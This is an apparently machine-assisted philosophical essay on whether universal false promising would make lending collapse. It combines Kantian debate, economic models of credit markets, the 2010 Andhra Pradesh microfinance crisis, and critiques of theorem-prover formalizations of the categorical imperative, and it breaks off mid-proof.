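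Mediums are a harder case for her, since there are no genuine conversations with the dead for the frauds to imitate. But a medium's customer may never discover that the message was false, whereas a lender discovers that a promise was false when the money is due. People who can learn from experience should therefore learn to distrust promises to repay sooner than they learn to distrust mediums.

Universal adoption also increases the number of liars. Herley's scammer looks for a few victims among a great many people. In the universalized world, everyone who needs money is looking for the same few victims, who will soon run out of it. Children may continually add new believers, but they have little to lend. Any particular borrower would therefore be very unlikely to succeed, though success would still be possible.

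Sesardić also argues that even if everyone distrusted promises, somebody could invent a new trick to convince a lender that his particular promise was sincere. But the trick would then have to be part of the maxim, and the test would require us to imagine everyone using it, so it would probably soon stop convincing lenders. A liar could instead adopt the maxim of inventing a new trick every time, and the outcome would then depend on whether liars or lenders adapted faster.

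### Lending without trust

Sesardić argues that even if no one believed promises any more, people could still borrow money by promising to repay it, because a lender doesn't have to trust a borrower whom he can force to pay. The lender can keep proof of the promise and sue for the debt with interest, or he can threaten violence, as some moneylenders already do with customers they expect to default. Sesardić thinks that fear could also replace trust in running the courts, which might themselves seem to depend on promises. A society could punish people who broke their promises, reward those who did the punishing and punish those who failed to.

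Korsgaard also expects lenders to look for other ways to secure repayment, but she does not think promising survives in these arrangements. On her view, a practice has a standard purpose, and when universal violation makes it useless for that purpose, people turn to something else and the practice ends. Parfit is similarly careful in *On What Matters*, where he says that "morally motivated, trust-involving promises" would cease to exist, which leaves open whether other kinds would survive.

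Sesardić considers Parfit's conclusion trivially true, since people who broke their word whenever it suited them would make no morally motivated promises. He also considers it beside the point, because Kant was trying to prove that nobody could use *any* kind of promise to get money by deception.

But enforcement does the liar little good. If the lender recovers his money with interest, the borrower's plan to keep it has failed. Sesardić almost admits this when he writes that such lenders would expect to have "the last laugh". The liar could say that he only wanted cash today, which an enforceable loan would give him. But Kant's borrower would struggle to get even that loan, because he *cannot* repay. Lawsuits and beatings work best on people who have money but won't repay. A lender who relied on them would want to know what the borrower owned, and would probably turn away a man with nothing.

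Sesardić also imagines a psychologist who studies how rarely people keep their promises by giving money to anyone in the study who promises to return it. This example disproves the claim that a promise nobody trusts could never produce a loan without enforcement. But it does little to help the false promiser, since the psychologist is in effect giving the money away, and the research budget would run out if everyone in need applied.

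### Whether an unbelieved promise is still a promise

A defender of Kant might say that people in Sesardić's world of threats and lawsuits would not be making promises. The Kant scholar Henry Allison holds that a promise nobody would believe does not count as one. O'Neill writes that if the other party knew you did not intend to keep your promise, it would be as though you had made none.

Sesardić replies that people don't use the word this way. Dictionaries define a promise as a declaration that one will do something, or as a declaration that gives the other person a right to expect it, and neither definition requires anyone to believe the declaration. He also argues, against O'Neill, that a deceitful promise creates an obligation even if the recipient recognizes the deceit.

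In *Kant and the King*, a paper that accuses Kant of making a lying promise to King Friedrich Wilhelm II, Sorensen and Proops also argue that an *insincere* promise is still a promise. They say that "false" describes what the speaker promises and does not mean that the promise is fake, just as a false belief is still a belief. They distinguish false promises from pretend ones, which are not promises. In their example, the insincere promises that Ronald Reagan made as president were promises, unlike those he made as an actor on stage.

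This shows that a speaker can make a promise insincerely, but not that he could make one if nobody believed him. Sorensen and Proops also describe promising as a kind of assurance. A soldier who promises his comrades not to break under torture invites them to make plans that depend on it. Nobody in Kant's imagined world would accept such an invitation. That gives Allison's view some support, although people could still make the invitation even if everybody declined it.

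On the logical reading, much depends on whether an unbelieved promise is still a promise. If it is, we can easily conceive of a world in which everyone in need makes false promises to lenders who laugh at them, and the contradiction disappears. Korsgaard offers a version that relies on acceptance instead of belief. She argues that you cannot make a promise of this sort to someone who will not accept it. But a lender who plans to sue may accept a promise without believing it.

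On the practical reading, it hardly matters what we call the borrower's words if the lender keeps his money. Sesardić also thinks the label is unimportant, but his reason is that some borrowers would still get the money.

### How much of the practice has to collapse

The collapse of a practice can mean that it ends, or only that it stops being useful to the agent. Sesardić assumes that Korsgaard's argument requires the lie to fail with *all* lenders, since any who remained ignorant could still be cheated. That would be a fair demand under the logical reading, which requires the act to be impossible. Korsgaard, however, says that under the practical reading the action only has to stop working, whether or not it still exists.

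Korsgaard's explanation of the contradiction suggests how ineffective false promising must become for it to arise. The liar relies on a piece of practical advice, "if you want some ready cash, you ought to make a false promise", while willing a world in which that advice would be false. It could be false even if false promises occasionally succeeded. If one in a thousand did, a man who needed money this week would still do better to sell something he owns.

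So the practical reading needs only the prediction that a false promise would no longer be a sensible way for the agent to get money, which is much easier to defend than the total collapse of promising. Children, eccentrics and research psychologists are counterexamples to "no one would believe", but they do not make false promising a good plan. Sesardić himself has no doubt that people would trust promises considerably less if all promises were untrustworthy.

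The weaker prediction makes it harder to tell when a maxim fails the test. Kant wrote that the promise and its end would be impossible, and something is either impossible or not. But a means can be poor to different degrees, and Korsgaard does not say how poor it has to be before there is a contradiction. Anyone who programmed a machine to run the test this way would have to choose a threshold, because the formula doesn't provide one.

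Some liars would also still be believed in a world where everyone made false promises. Suppose Karli's friend Jan is exceptionally trusting and would lend Karli the money however dishonest everyone else became. A false promise would still get Karli the money, so her maxim seems to pass the test, even though cheating a trusting friend is, if anything, worse than cheating a bank.

Korsgaard may be able to answer this objection, because she tells us to imagine the act as the *standard procedure* for achieving its purpose. If false promises were the standard way to raise cash, other people would already have made them to Jan, and she would have either less money or less trust. The test is meant to catch actions that work only because they are exceptional, and Karli's promise is one of them if it depends on few people having tried the same thing with Jan. The reply would fail if Jan had unlimited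 money and could not learn from experience.

### Refusing bribes

Even a complete collapse does not always count against a maxim. The philosopher Franz Brentano made this point in a note to *The Origin of the Knowledge of Right and Wrong*, which he first gave as a lecture in 1889. He was attacking Kant's argument that a law of keeping other people's deposits would abolish itself because no deposits would be left for it to apply to. Brentano thought this absurd, because a law that stops people from doing something has had an effect and so still exists.

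He then used the same reasoning to show that one may take a bribe. If everyone refused bribes, nobody would offer them. The law of refusing bribes would then have nothing to apply to and would abolish itself, so refusing must be wrong. This parody's prediction is at least as plausible as Kant's about promising, since there is little point in offering bribes to people who never take them. A program that treated the end of any practice as a contradiction would forbid officials to refuse bribes.

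The cases differ in the agent's relation to the practice. The false promiser needs the practice of promising to get his money, whereas an official who refuses bribes to keep her decisions fair can still achieve that purpose in a world where nobody offers them. Korsgaard defends charity against Bradley in the same way.

The purpose in a maxim can change the verdict even when the act stays the same. Suppose an official turns down small bribes because he is holding out for a larger one. If everyone did this, people might well stop offering bribes, and he would never get the larger one. His maxim fails, while that of an official who refuses bribes out of honesty passes, although both refuse the money and bribery ends in both worlds.

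The logical reading can also allow the honest refusal, but only with a rephrased maxim. Korsgaard suggests that a defender of this reading could state the maxim of charity as helping those who need it. A person can hold that maxim in a world where nobody needs help, though she would have no occasion to act on it. Similarly, the official's maxim could be to refuse any bribe he is offered.

But the false promiser can rephrase his maxim too. He could adopt the maxim of making a false promise whenever someone will believe it, and in a world where no one believes promises, this maxim would also never require him to act. Richard McCarty argues in *False Negatives of the Categorical Imperative* that appropriate conditional clauses can make permissible maxims pass the test without letting impermissible ones pass. Much then depends on which clauses are appropriate, and it is hard to see how to decide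 this without considering the agent's purpose, since the false promiser doesn't get his money if the occasion to act never arises, while the official is happy with that outcome.

Purposes do not settle every case, however. Sensen (2014), in *Universalizing as a Moral Demand*, lists both bribery and paying a credit card bill on time as standard objections to Kant. Card companies depend on customers who run up debts at high interest, so if everyone paid on time there would be no credit cards. A customer who pays promptly just to stay out of debt would lose nothing by this. But one who does so to get a few weeks of free credit at other customers' expense would lose that credit. Someone who plays tennis at ten on Sunday mornings because everybody else is in church would also have his plan defeated if everyone adopted it. Both plans work only because other people act differently, yet neither seems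 wrong.

One Kantian response is to test only very general maxims, such as developing one's talents, and to treat Sunday tennis as one way of carrying them out. Sensen finds this promising, but worries that philosophers would be adjusting the procedure to get the results they already want. He proposes asking whether the agent exempts himself from a rule he regards as objectively necessary, as if he mattered more than other people. On this view, a driver may take a back road to avoid a traffic jam, but may not use the emergency lane out of a feeling of superiority to everyone waiting. Both drivers would lose their advantage if everyone copied them, so we could not distinguish the two cases by predicting the effect on traffic.

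## When lenders stop lending: a worked model of lost trust

Sesardić and Kant's defenders disagree about how many people would still believe a borrower if everyone made false promises. But a lender can make a hundred loans without deciding whether to believe each borrower. She can expect some to cheat her and calculate whether the rest will pay enough to cover the loss. We can therefore treat "no one would believe it" as a claim about whether lending would still be profitable, which a simple model with invented numbers can illustrate.

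### The break-even condition

Suppose a lender cannot tell honest borrowers from dishonest ones. Let q be the share who repay, r the interest rate, and c the fraction of a loan that she recovers from defaulters, for example by suing them. For every 1 she lends, a borrower who repays gives her 1 + r, and she gets c from one who doesn't. On average she at least breaks even if

*q(1 + r) + (1 − q)c ≥ 1.*

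If everyone adopts the false-promise maxim, q falls. In Sesardić's version, people lie only when it is in their interest, so q is the share of borrowers who would gain more by repaying than by cheating. He thinks lawsuits and threats could replace trust. These raise c, but they may also raise q by frightening people into repaying.

Sesardić imagines a world in which 20 percent of promises are deceitful and nobody can tell which. He concludes that one would be entitled to trust any of them, since each has a probability of 0.8 of being honest. But suppose a lender charges 10 percent interest and recovers nothing from defaulters. A loan of 100 then has a 0.8 chance of returning 110, so it returns 88 on average. She should refuse to lend, even though the borrower's promise is probably honest, because she gains 10 if it is honest and loses 100 if it is not. To break even at that interest rate,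 she needs about 91 percent of borrowers to repay.

By the same arithmetic, a trusting lender who kept lending at these odds would have 28% of their money left after ten rounds.

Sesardić could reply that the lender should charge more. At 25 percent interest, the eighty honest borrowers pay back exactly what she lent to all hundred. So he is right about high-interest loans, but only if the share of liars stays at 20 percent when the rate goes up.

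### Why charging more may not help

It probably would not stay there. The more people owe, the more they gain by not paying, and a borrower who never meant to repay doesn't care what the rate is. Suppose that q = 0.9 − r, so that nine in ten borrowers would repay an interest-free loan and each extra percentage point of interest makes one more borrower in a hundred default. At 10 percent interest, this gives Sesardić's 80 percent. The lender loses money and raises her rate to the 25 percent she needs to break even. Now only 65 percent repay, and she would need 54 percent interest. At 54 percent, only 36 percent repay, and she would need 177 percent, but nobody repays once the rate reaches 90 percent.

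The lender can't break even at any interest rate. The best she can do is charge no interest and get back 90 out of every 100 she lends. So lending stops, although most borrowers would have repaid at low rates. Kant's conclusion holds here without his premise that nobody would believe a borrower.

The temptation to default might grow more slowly as the rate rises. If q = 0.95 − 0.5r, the same process of raising the rate to cover losses settles at about 13 percent, where 88.5 percent of borrowers repay and their interest covers the losses on the rest. Better enforcement can also keep lenders in the market. With q = 0.9 − r, lending survives at 10 percent interest if the lender recovers 60 percent of each bad loan. Four in five borrowers then repay, and she risks only 40 of every 100 she lends. Her 10 in interest is 25 percent of that 40, just enough to cover the defaults. If she recovers only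 half of each bad loan, the most she can get back is 99 per 100 lent, so she stops lending.

| Share who repay | Recovered from defaulters | Highest average return on 100 | Lowest rate that breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 − r | Nothing | 90, at 0 percent | None |
| 0.95 − 0.5r | Nothing | 105, at 45 percent | About 13 percent |
| 0.9 − r | 50 percent | 99, at 20 percent | None |
| 0.9 − r | 60 percent | 102, at 25 percent | 10 percent |

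A false promise still works in the two worlds where lending survives. At 10 percent interest with 60 percent recovery, a liar borrows 100, the lender recovers 60, and the liar keeps 40. The eighty honest borrowers pay a total of 800 in interest, which equals what the twenty liars keep. On the practical reading, the maxim seems to pass in this world and fail in the one where lenders recover only half, so a modest error in estimating c could reverse the verdict.

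A defender of Kant could object that a world where 80 percent repay is not one in which everyone has adopted the maxim. The objection would be right if most borrowers, like Kant's, could not repay. Otherwise, whether it holds depends on how many people would gain by cheating, which we can't learn from the maxim.

### Markets that unravel

Economists have studied this kind of failure since *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) showed how a market can disappear when sellers know more than buyers. In Akerlof's example, the quality of used cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times that, so both could gain from the sale of any car. But buyers can't tell the cars apart. At a price of 1, only owners of cars worth 1 or less to them will sell. The average quality on offer is then 0.5, which makes the average car worth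 0.75 to a buyer, who won't pay 1 for it. If the price falls to 0.75, the owners of the better remaining cars withdraw them, and the average falls again. At any price, buyers value the average car on sale at no more than three quarters of that price, so nobody trades.

This is adverse selection, in which the terms of a deal attract the people one would least like to deal with. In a later essay, *Writing the "The Market for 'Lemons'"* (2003), Akerlof traces the problem to horse traders, who have always asked "if he wants to sell that horse, do I really want to buy it?" A lender could similarly ask whether to lend to someone who is happy to borrow at 50 percent.

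Akerlof argued that the cost of dishonesty includes both the money lost to cheats and the honest business that never takes place. In the collapsed loan market, nine people in ten would have repaid an interest-free loan, but none of them can borrow.

Akerlof also applied the idea to credit in India, where large city banks charged their best customers 6 to 10 percent, while village moneylenders charged 15, 25 or even 50. He explained that people gave credit only where they could easily enforce repayment or personally knew the borrower's character. An outsider who borrowed from a bank to lend in the village would have neither advantage, so he would attract the borrowers whom the moneylender had turned away, and lose money. A mill manager had told Akerlof that cotton-ginning companies in Iran, which lent money to growers as a sideline, expected large losses in their first years because they did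 not yet know the local people.

In the break-even model, enforcement raises c, and personal knowledge raises q among the borrowers the lender accepts. So the same maxim could end lending between strangers but not in a village where the lender knows the borrowers. A machine that predicted a single outcome for all lenders would miss this difference.

A change in price does not make Akerlof's cars any worse, but a higher interest rate may make a borrower's conduct worse. In *Credit Rationing in Markets with Imperfect Information*, Stiglitz and Weiss (1981) described two effects of a higher rate on borrowers who are risky rather than dishonest. The selection effect is that borrowers with safe projects drop out because they expect to pay the higher rate, while those with gambles stay because they pay only if they win. The incentive effect is that a borrower with a choice of projects may switch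 to the gamble. For both reasons, a bank's average return can fall as its rate goes up.

Stiglitz and Weiss used this to explain why banks turn people away instead of raising the interest rate until demand falls. When q = 0.95 − 0.5r, the lender's return peaks at a rate of 45 percent. If she had too little money for everyone who applied at that rate, she would refuse some of them, even if they offered 60 percent. This is credit rationing, and it is milder than collapse because other borrowers who look the same do get loans. But Stiglitz and Weiss also describe identifiable groups that cannot borrow at any rate, because even the best return from lending to them is below what the bank pays for its money. The borrowers with q = 0.9 − r and no recovery are such a group.

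Lenders can also demand collateral, property that they can keep if the borrower defaults. Stiglitz and Weiss found that this can backfire too, because the people with the most to pledge may be the most willing to take risks.

### How suddenly a market can go

The closest published model to the break-even model is Mankiw's (1986) model of student loans, in *The Allocation of Credit and Financial Collapse*. Banks in it can always put their money in a safe asset such as Treasury bills, so they lend only if the share of students who repay, multiplied by what each owes, matches the safe return. Only the students know how likely they are to repay. Mankiw calls the market "collapsed" if no interest rate meets the banks' condition. He keeps each student's probability of repaying fixed, so a higher rate affects only who borrows. But he notes that one could instead model students as more or less honest,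 in which case repayment might depend on the rate.

In one of his examples, every student's education has the same expected payoff, and their probabilities of repaying are spread evenly from 0 to 1. No bank will lend unless the payoff is at least twice the safe return. If the payoff falls from just above that threshold to just below it, lending drops from every student to none.

The same thing can happen in the invented numbers above, where the lender has so far needed only to get her money back. Suppose she could earn 5 percent safely elsewhere. With q = 0.95 − 0.5r, she still lends, but the rate rises from 13 to 40 percent. If the safe return rises to 6 percent, she stops lending even though nobody has become less honest, because her average return never exceeds 105.1.

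Lenders can usually break even at two different interest rates. In the 13 percent case, they would also break even at 77 percent, with far fewer people repaying. Mankiw explains why we should expect only the lower rate. If every other bank charged the higher rate, a bank could charge less, attract better borrowers, and make a profit. This partly answers the worry that a universalized world might settle into either trust or suspicion, but only for markets where lenders compete and are free to try a lower rate.

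Such a market is hard to forecast because lending may continue almost normally while dishonesty spreads, then stop after a small further increase. Evidence about how lenders respond to a few more defaults may therefore be a poor guide to what they would do if everyone adopted the maxim.

### What the promise still tells the lender

In these calculations the lender ignores what the borrower says. Kant thought people would laugh at the words, and game theorists have studied when words are worth listening to. They call a message cheap talk if sending it does not itself change the sender's payoff and binds nobody. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analyzed a sender who knows something that a receiver needs to know before acting. In equilibrium, the sender in effect divides the possible facts into ranges and reveals only which range the truth falls in. Under some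 further assumptions, the receiver can learn more from the message when the two want more similar things. If there is only one range, she learns nothing from it.

"I will repay you" is close to that extreme. An honest borrower and a swindler both want the lender to believe it, so both say it, and hearing it doesn't change her estimate of q. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, reject both the view that talk generally leads to efficient outcomes and the view that nobody should ever believe it. If two people want to meet and one says where she will be, the other has every reason to believe her. If everyone made false promises, lenders would stop believing promises to repay, but people would not necessarily stop believing each other about where to meet.

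Instead of giving his word, a borrower could offer bank records, which are harder to fake. But Kartik (2003), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, found that as the cost of misreporting becomes small, the outcome approaches that of cheap talk, where misreporting costs nothing. Documents would help a lender only while forging them remained expensive.

So lending can continue even after promises become uninformative. In the world where lending continues at 13 percent, the lender ignores everyone's assurances and relies on the odds. The liar still gets his money, though he has deceived her only about which group he belongs to.

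*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025), a study of hiring, gives an idea of how this might look. It estimates a model of a labor market and simulates what would happen if large language models made written applications useless as evidence of ability. Employers in the simulation kept hiring, but they chose less well. They hired workers in the top fifth by ability 19 percent less often than before, and those in the bottom fifth 14 percent more often.

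### Borrowers who come back

A borrower who will need another loan can have a selfish reason to repay this one. Suppose a market trader borrows 100 every year at 10 percent, and each loan leaves her 30 better off after she has repaid 110. If she defaults, she keeps the 110 but nobody lends to her again. If she values money a year away at 80 percent of money now, her future loans are worth 120 to her, which is more than she would gain by defaulting, so she repays. She therefore never makes a false promise, even if she has adopted the maxim of making one whenever it pays.

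Higher rates weaken this motive as well. At 25 percent she gains only 15 from each loan, so her future loans are worth 60, less than the 125 she owes. She would default, which is one reason for q to fall as r rises.

Reputation also limits how much a lender can safely advance. Sesardić's swindler repays small loans to win a big one. But a lender who knows the trader's situation will see that she has no reason to repay a single loan of 200, since she would owe 220 and lose only 120 by defaulting. At 10 percent interest, the lender should stop at about 109. The swindler's trick works on lenders who treat a good record as evidence of character, but under the universal law they would have no reason to treat it that way.

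Stiglitz and Weiss mention lower rates for good borrowers, and access to credit itself, as ways for banks to encourage repayment. The threat of losing future loans works only if a borrower who defaults can't go to another lender and expects her present lender to stay in business. If she thinks he will close next year, future loans from him are worth nothing to her, and she keeps the 110. If all his borrowers think so, he will close. The same people with the same maxim could therefore sustain lending or destroy it, depending on what they expect.

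None of this helps Kant's borrower, who cannot repay however much he would like another loan.

### Andhra Pradesh, 2010

We can't observe a world in which everyone makes false promises, but in at least one large market almost every borrower stopped repaying. On October 15, 2010, the government of the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh unexpectedly issued an emergency ordinance against microfinance companies, which make small loans to poor households that have no collateral. The companies had to suspend operations and register in each district before they could lend or collect there again. Nearly 100 percent of their borrowers in the state defaulted. Within a year, the total value of outstanding microloans across India fell by about 20 percent, or more than a billion dollars.

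In *Measuring the Equilibrium Impacts of Credit* (2018, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2021), Breza and Kinnan studied the effects outside Andhra Pradesh, where there were no significant defaults but lenders that had lost money in Andhra Pradesh had less to lend. They obtained records from 25 lenders and calculated how exposed each district had been. For example, if half of a district's loans came from a lender with 40 percent of its loans in Andhra Pradesh and half came from a lender with none there, the district's exposure was 20 percent. They used national household surveys to compare changes in more and less exposed districts that had similar amounts of lending before the crisis.

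By 2012, households in exposed districts had about 1,300 rupees less in microcredit on average, roughly half the level in unexposed districts. The daily wage for casual work was 6.4 rupees, or about 4 percent, lower than it would otherwise have been, and households earned 86 rupees less a week from labor. Breza and Kinnan estimate that each rupee of lost credit reduced consumption by about 2.9 rupees. The fall in wages also affected people who had never borrowed.

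The design provides convincing evidence that the lenders' losses caused the fall in lending. Where exposed and unexposed lenders worked in the same district, only the exposed ones cut back. Exposed districts tended to be closer to Andhra Pradesh, but the results hold when Breza and Kinnan leave out the districts on its border. The size of the credit loss is less certain, because the 25 lenders made up only about 18 percent of the market and the household survey of debts came from a single year, after the crisis.

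Korsgaard expected lenders who could not rely on promises to find other ways of securing repayment. But in the exposed districts, at least, unexposed microlenders did not quickly make up the lost credit, and Breza and Kinnan found no evidence that bank lending grew. New lenders would have needed branches and staff, and they had no shared register of microfinance borrowers to check who had repaid earlier loans.

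The crisis was not, however, a test of Kant's thought experiment. As far as anyone knows, most of the borrowers in Andhra Pradesh meant to repay when they took out their loans, so their promises were broken rather than false. They broke them after the government had stopped the companies from collecting. Lending in the state stopped because the ordinance halted it along with collection, not because lenders had drawn conclusions about their customers' honesty, so we cannot tell what distrust alone would have done. In the break-even model, the government pushed q and c toward zero at the same time.

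Elsewhere, lending fell even though borrowers were still repaying, because Indian banks, which supplied most of the microlenders' funds, largely refused to make them new loans. A program that inferred from this episode that lending falls when borrowers become untrustworthy would be wrong about most of the country.

Borrowers outside Andhra Pradesh kept paying even though they may have expected their lenders to have no new loan for them right away. Executives at six of the lenders told Breza and Kinnan that loan officers had kept visiting the villages to explain the delays, which made people confident that they could eventually borrow again. This is the lenders' own account and nobody tested it, but it fits the example of the trader, who repays as long as she expects her lender to survive.

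Lending began to recover in 2013, after India's central bank took over full regulation of the for-profit companies, which ruled out similar ordinances in other states. Under a universal law of false promising, lenders would have no such reason to return, because borrowers would default on account of their own maxim, which no regulator could change.

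## How theorem provers are told that trust collapses

The break-even model needs figures for repayment and recovery before it can predict that lending will stop. The systems of Singh and Olson contain no such figures. They use theorem provers, which can establish only what follows from their premises. For a prover to conclude that a false promise would fail, its designer has to supply a background premise, a factual assumption that implies the failure.

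### Why consistency is not enough

In *Deontological Machine Ethics*, Powers (2005) considered a machine that classifies actions as forbidden, permissible or obligatory by testing whether their maxims are consistent. He warned that the test might be vacuous, because it might forbid only maxims that obviously contradict themselves.

When universalized, Karli's maxim becomes "Everyone who wants travel money makes a false promise to somebody." This describes an unpleasant world, but it is consistent, even if we add that Karli makes a false promise to Jan and hopes to get money by it. To find a contradiction, a theorem prover needs further rules saying that lies lead to disbelief and that disbelief leads people to refuse to lend. Powers suggested adding such "buttressing" rules to the test.

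*Prospects for a Kantian Machine* (Powers 2011, first published in 2006) describes three ways a machine might apply Kant's formula. It could deduce what to do directly from facts. It could use commonsense reasoning based on nonmonotonic logic, in which, unlike in ordinary deduction, a new fact can make the machine withdraw a conclusion. Or it could treat ethical deliberation like belief revision and fit each new maxim into the set it already holds. According to the survey *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020), it is unclear how the machine would update that set.

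Nonmonotonic logic suits reasoning about promises because generalizations about promises have exceptions. "Lenders believe borrowers" is a useful rule, but in ordinary logic a single lender who doesn't believe a borrower contradicts it. Nonmonotonic logic lets us assume that a lender believes a borrower until we have evidence otherwise.

This helps with exceptions to a rule, but somebody still has to write the rule, and Powers did not. Lindner and Bentzen (2018), in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, noted that he gave no details of a formalization or a program, and concluded that formalizing the universal law test was in effect still an open problem.

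### Trust as a default

There was already one small program, however. Ganascia (2007), in *Ethical System Formalization using Non-Monotonic Logics*, modeled Kant's view of lying in answer set programming, a language in which a programmer writes rules and a solver finds the sets of statements that satisfy them. In plain English, the main rules are:

- If I adopt the maxim of lying when someone questions me, so does everyone else.
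- Anyone who has a maxim of lying is untrustworthy.
- I trust anyone whom the program can't show to be untrustworthy.
- There must be at least one person whom I can trust.

If I adopt the maxim of lying, everyone becomes untrustworthy and the last rule fails. The program therefore requires me to tell the truth, even to a murderer who is looking for my friend. (As printed, the rule about trusting at least one person has an extra "not", which would make it require an untrustworthy person instead. This is presumably a misprint, since Ganascia tested the program and describes the opposite result.)

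Trust in this program is a default, as Powers proposed, and one liar does not end it for everyone. Ganascia adds a man called Peter, who lies whenever the truth could lead to a murder. I then stop trusting Peter but can go on trusting others. The rule is still crude, because I stop trusting Peter entirely even though he lies in only one kind of emergency.

The program does not represent what the liar is trying to achieve. It rejects a world without trust because the designer ruled such worlds out, not because the liar's plan depends on trust. It would also reject a maxim that ended trust but did not depend on it. Korsgaard's answer to Hegel was that the loss of a practice counts against a maxim only if the agent intends to use that practice, and the program cannot check for that intention.

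### Singh's convention of trust

Singh's system does include the agent's goal. It runs in a theorem prover called Isabelle/HOL, which checks every step of a proof. Singh starts from an existing logic of obligation, in which every statement is true or false at each of a number of possible worlds, and adds Kant's formula as an axiom. The axiom depends on two definitions:

- A maxim is *effective* for an agent if, at every world, the agent wills it if and only if its goal is achieved.
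- A maxim is *not universalizable* if, when everyone wills it, it is not effective.

The axiom prohibits any well-formed maxim that is not universalizable. To apply it to lies, Singh defines a lie as a maxim whose act requires knowingly uttering a falsehood and whose goal requires someone to believe it. The system also needs information about how people would respond, so Singh adds a premise called the convention of trust, under which no one believes a particular statement if everyone utters it as a falsehood.

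1. Suppose everyone wills the maxim of telling a certain lie, and the circumstances for telling it hold.
2. Everyone therefore tells the lie.
3. By the convention of trust, nobody believes it.
4. The goal requires somebody to believe it, so nobody achieves the goal.
5. The agent wills the maxim without achieving its goal, so the maxim is not effective, and the axiom prohibits it.

The third step is the prediction, which comes entirely from the premise. Singh calls the premise "so well-accepted that most philosophers do not bother to justify it". Sesardić complained about this habit.

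The premise is much easier to defend than the claim Sesardić attacks, because it concerns a single statement that everybody lies about. If everyone knowingly utters the same falsehood, then everyone knows it is false, so nobody believes it. This would be true even if people still trusted one another as much as before.

But Karli and the other travelers tell different lies. Karli says that Karli will repay Jan, while another traveler says that he will repay his uncle. Only one person tells each lie, so the convention of trust doesn't apply to any of them. To cover false promises, the premise would have to be that nobody believes any statement of a certain *type* once enough people abuse that type, which is the claim in dispute.

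Singh also applies the system to jokes. As Korsgaard pointed out, a joke can amuse people without deceiving them, so, unlike a lie, it can achieve its goal even if no one believes it. This is a good reason to treat jokes and lies differently, but it relies on definitions that Singh describes as thin. An April Fools' joke, which works only if the victim believes it for a while, would count as a lie.

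### The premise the proof does not use

Isabelle can list the facts a proof relies on, which Singh considers an advantage. Surprisingly, the list for the lying proof omits the convention of trust and even the assumption that the maxim is a lie. It includes the assumptions that the maxim has three parts, that it is well-formed and that its circumstances hold.

The definition of a well-formed maxim seems to be responsible. It is supposed to exclude only circular maxims, such as the one about eating breakfast. But as printed, it requires "if the circumstances hold, the goal is achieved" and "if the circumstances hold, the agent acts" to both be false at every world. In classical logic, a conditional is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So a maxim is well-formed only if, at every world, the circumstances hold, the agent does not act and the goal is not achieved.

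Nobody can will such a maxim at any world, because willing it means acting whenever the circumstances hold. The statement "if everyone wills it, it is not effective" is then true only because its first half is never true. Every well-formed maxim therefore counts as not universalizable, and the axiom prohibits it.

Singh prints a small model that fits this reading. Nitpick, a program that looks for counterexamples, found a case in which the universal law fails in the original logic. The case has one person and one world, in which the circumstances hold, the person doesn't act and the goal isn't achieved. The maxim counts as not universalizable there, although the only person in the model does not will it.

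The steps that prohibit lying would thus also prohibit repaying a loan when it is due in order to keep one's word. They would also prohibit the joke, because that example uses the same three assumptions. Yet Isabelle proved that the joke is permissible. Unless a maxim can be both permissible and prohibited, the assumptions about the joke must contradict one another, and anything follows from contradictory assumptions. Singh used Nitpick to check that the axiom is consistent with the logic, but the printed check omits the extra assumptions in each example.

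A designer could probably repair the definition by requiring only that the circumstances fail to imply the goal and the act at *some* world. The proof about lying would then need something like the convention of trust. The definition of an effective maxim would also need work. Under the current definition, someone who saves up in order to travel has an ineffective maxim if, in even one possible world, she saves nothing and an aunt pays for the trip, because she achieves the goal there without willing the maxim. A better definition would require only that saving works in worlds where everyone saves.

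These faults do not affect the informal argument, which Singh takes from Korsgaard. But because of them, the theorem prover's matching result is no evidence that trust would collapse, or even that the collapse would make lying wrong.

### Permission by missing premise

The murderer at the door requires more assumptions about belief. Singh supplies three:

- Protecting the victim requires the murderer to believe that she is not at home.
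- If someone thinks a speaker is lying, they do not believe what the speaker says.
- If a maxim is universal, people expect anyone who believes that its circumstances hold to act on it.

Singh regards the assumption about universal maxims as the heaviest. Together, the assumptions imply that the lie would fail if the murderer thought the householder had recognized him, because he would then expect a lie and search the house. But on Korsgaard's account, the murderer thinks the householder does not know who he is, so the assumptions give him no reason to be suspicious.

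The system classifies the lie as permissible. In a comment on the proof, Singh explains that it does not use the commonsense assumptions because they are too weak to generate a prohibition. The proof cites only the assumptions that the murderer's own maxim is well-formed and that there is a murderer at the door, neither of which concerns whether he would believe the lie.

So the permission reflects, at most, the lack of a premise strong enough to show that the lie would fail, rather than a prediction that it would work. Someone who expected murderers to become suspicious of all householders could add that as a premise, and the intended argument would then prohibit the lie. The axiom cannot settle the matter by itself, because it gives a condition for prohibiting a maxim but none for permitting one.

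Singh also ran eight tests of how well the system matches the philosophical literature, and compared it with the original logic and with a formalization that Moshe Kroy published in 1976. The original logic passed none, Kroy's version passed two and Singh's passed all eight. Four of the tests concern the logic of obligation:

- The axiom adds something to the original logic.
- Whatever is obligatory for one person is obligatory for everyone.
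- Obligations never contradict each other.
- A duty to do two things is the same as a duty to do each of them.

The other four tests check that the system evaluates maxims rather than bare acts, that it prohibits acts that cannot be universalized, and that it can prohibit both conventional and natural acts. A system that prohibited everything would pass the tests about conventional and natural acts. None of the eight tests checks whether the system permits a harmless maxim or whether a premise about human behavior is true. The tests could not have revealed that the convention of trust was idle.

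### Olson's proof, line by line

Olson aims to improve on this treatment of effectiveness by representing causes directly. A formula can state that Karli's false promise *causes* her to have travel money, rather than merely that the two occur together. Three rules about rational agents do most of the work:

- An agent who wills something does not will its opposite.
- An agent who wills something also wills whatever follows from it.
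- An agent who wills a maxim takes its act to be a cause of its purpose.

Olson then adds three background premises about Karli's world:

- **B1.** Someone other than Karli wills to have travel money.
- **B2.** Promising to repay causes the promiser to have travel money only if the recipient believes the promise.
- **B3.** People believe promises to repay only if nobody in their world makes a false one.

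The proof supposes that Karli wills both her maxim and UL(M), the universal law that everyone who wills travel money makes a false promise to somebody.

1. By B1, the universal law applies to at least one other person, so somebody makes a false promise. Karli wills whatever follows from the law, so she wills this.
2. By B3, if anyone makes a false promise, nobody believes promises to repay. Karli therefore wills a world in which nobody believes them.
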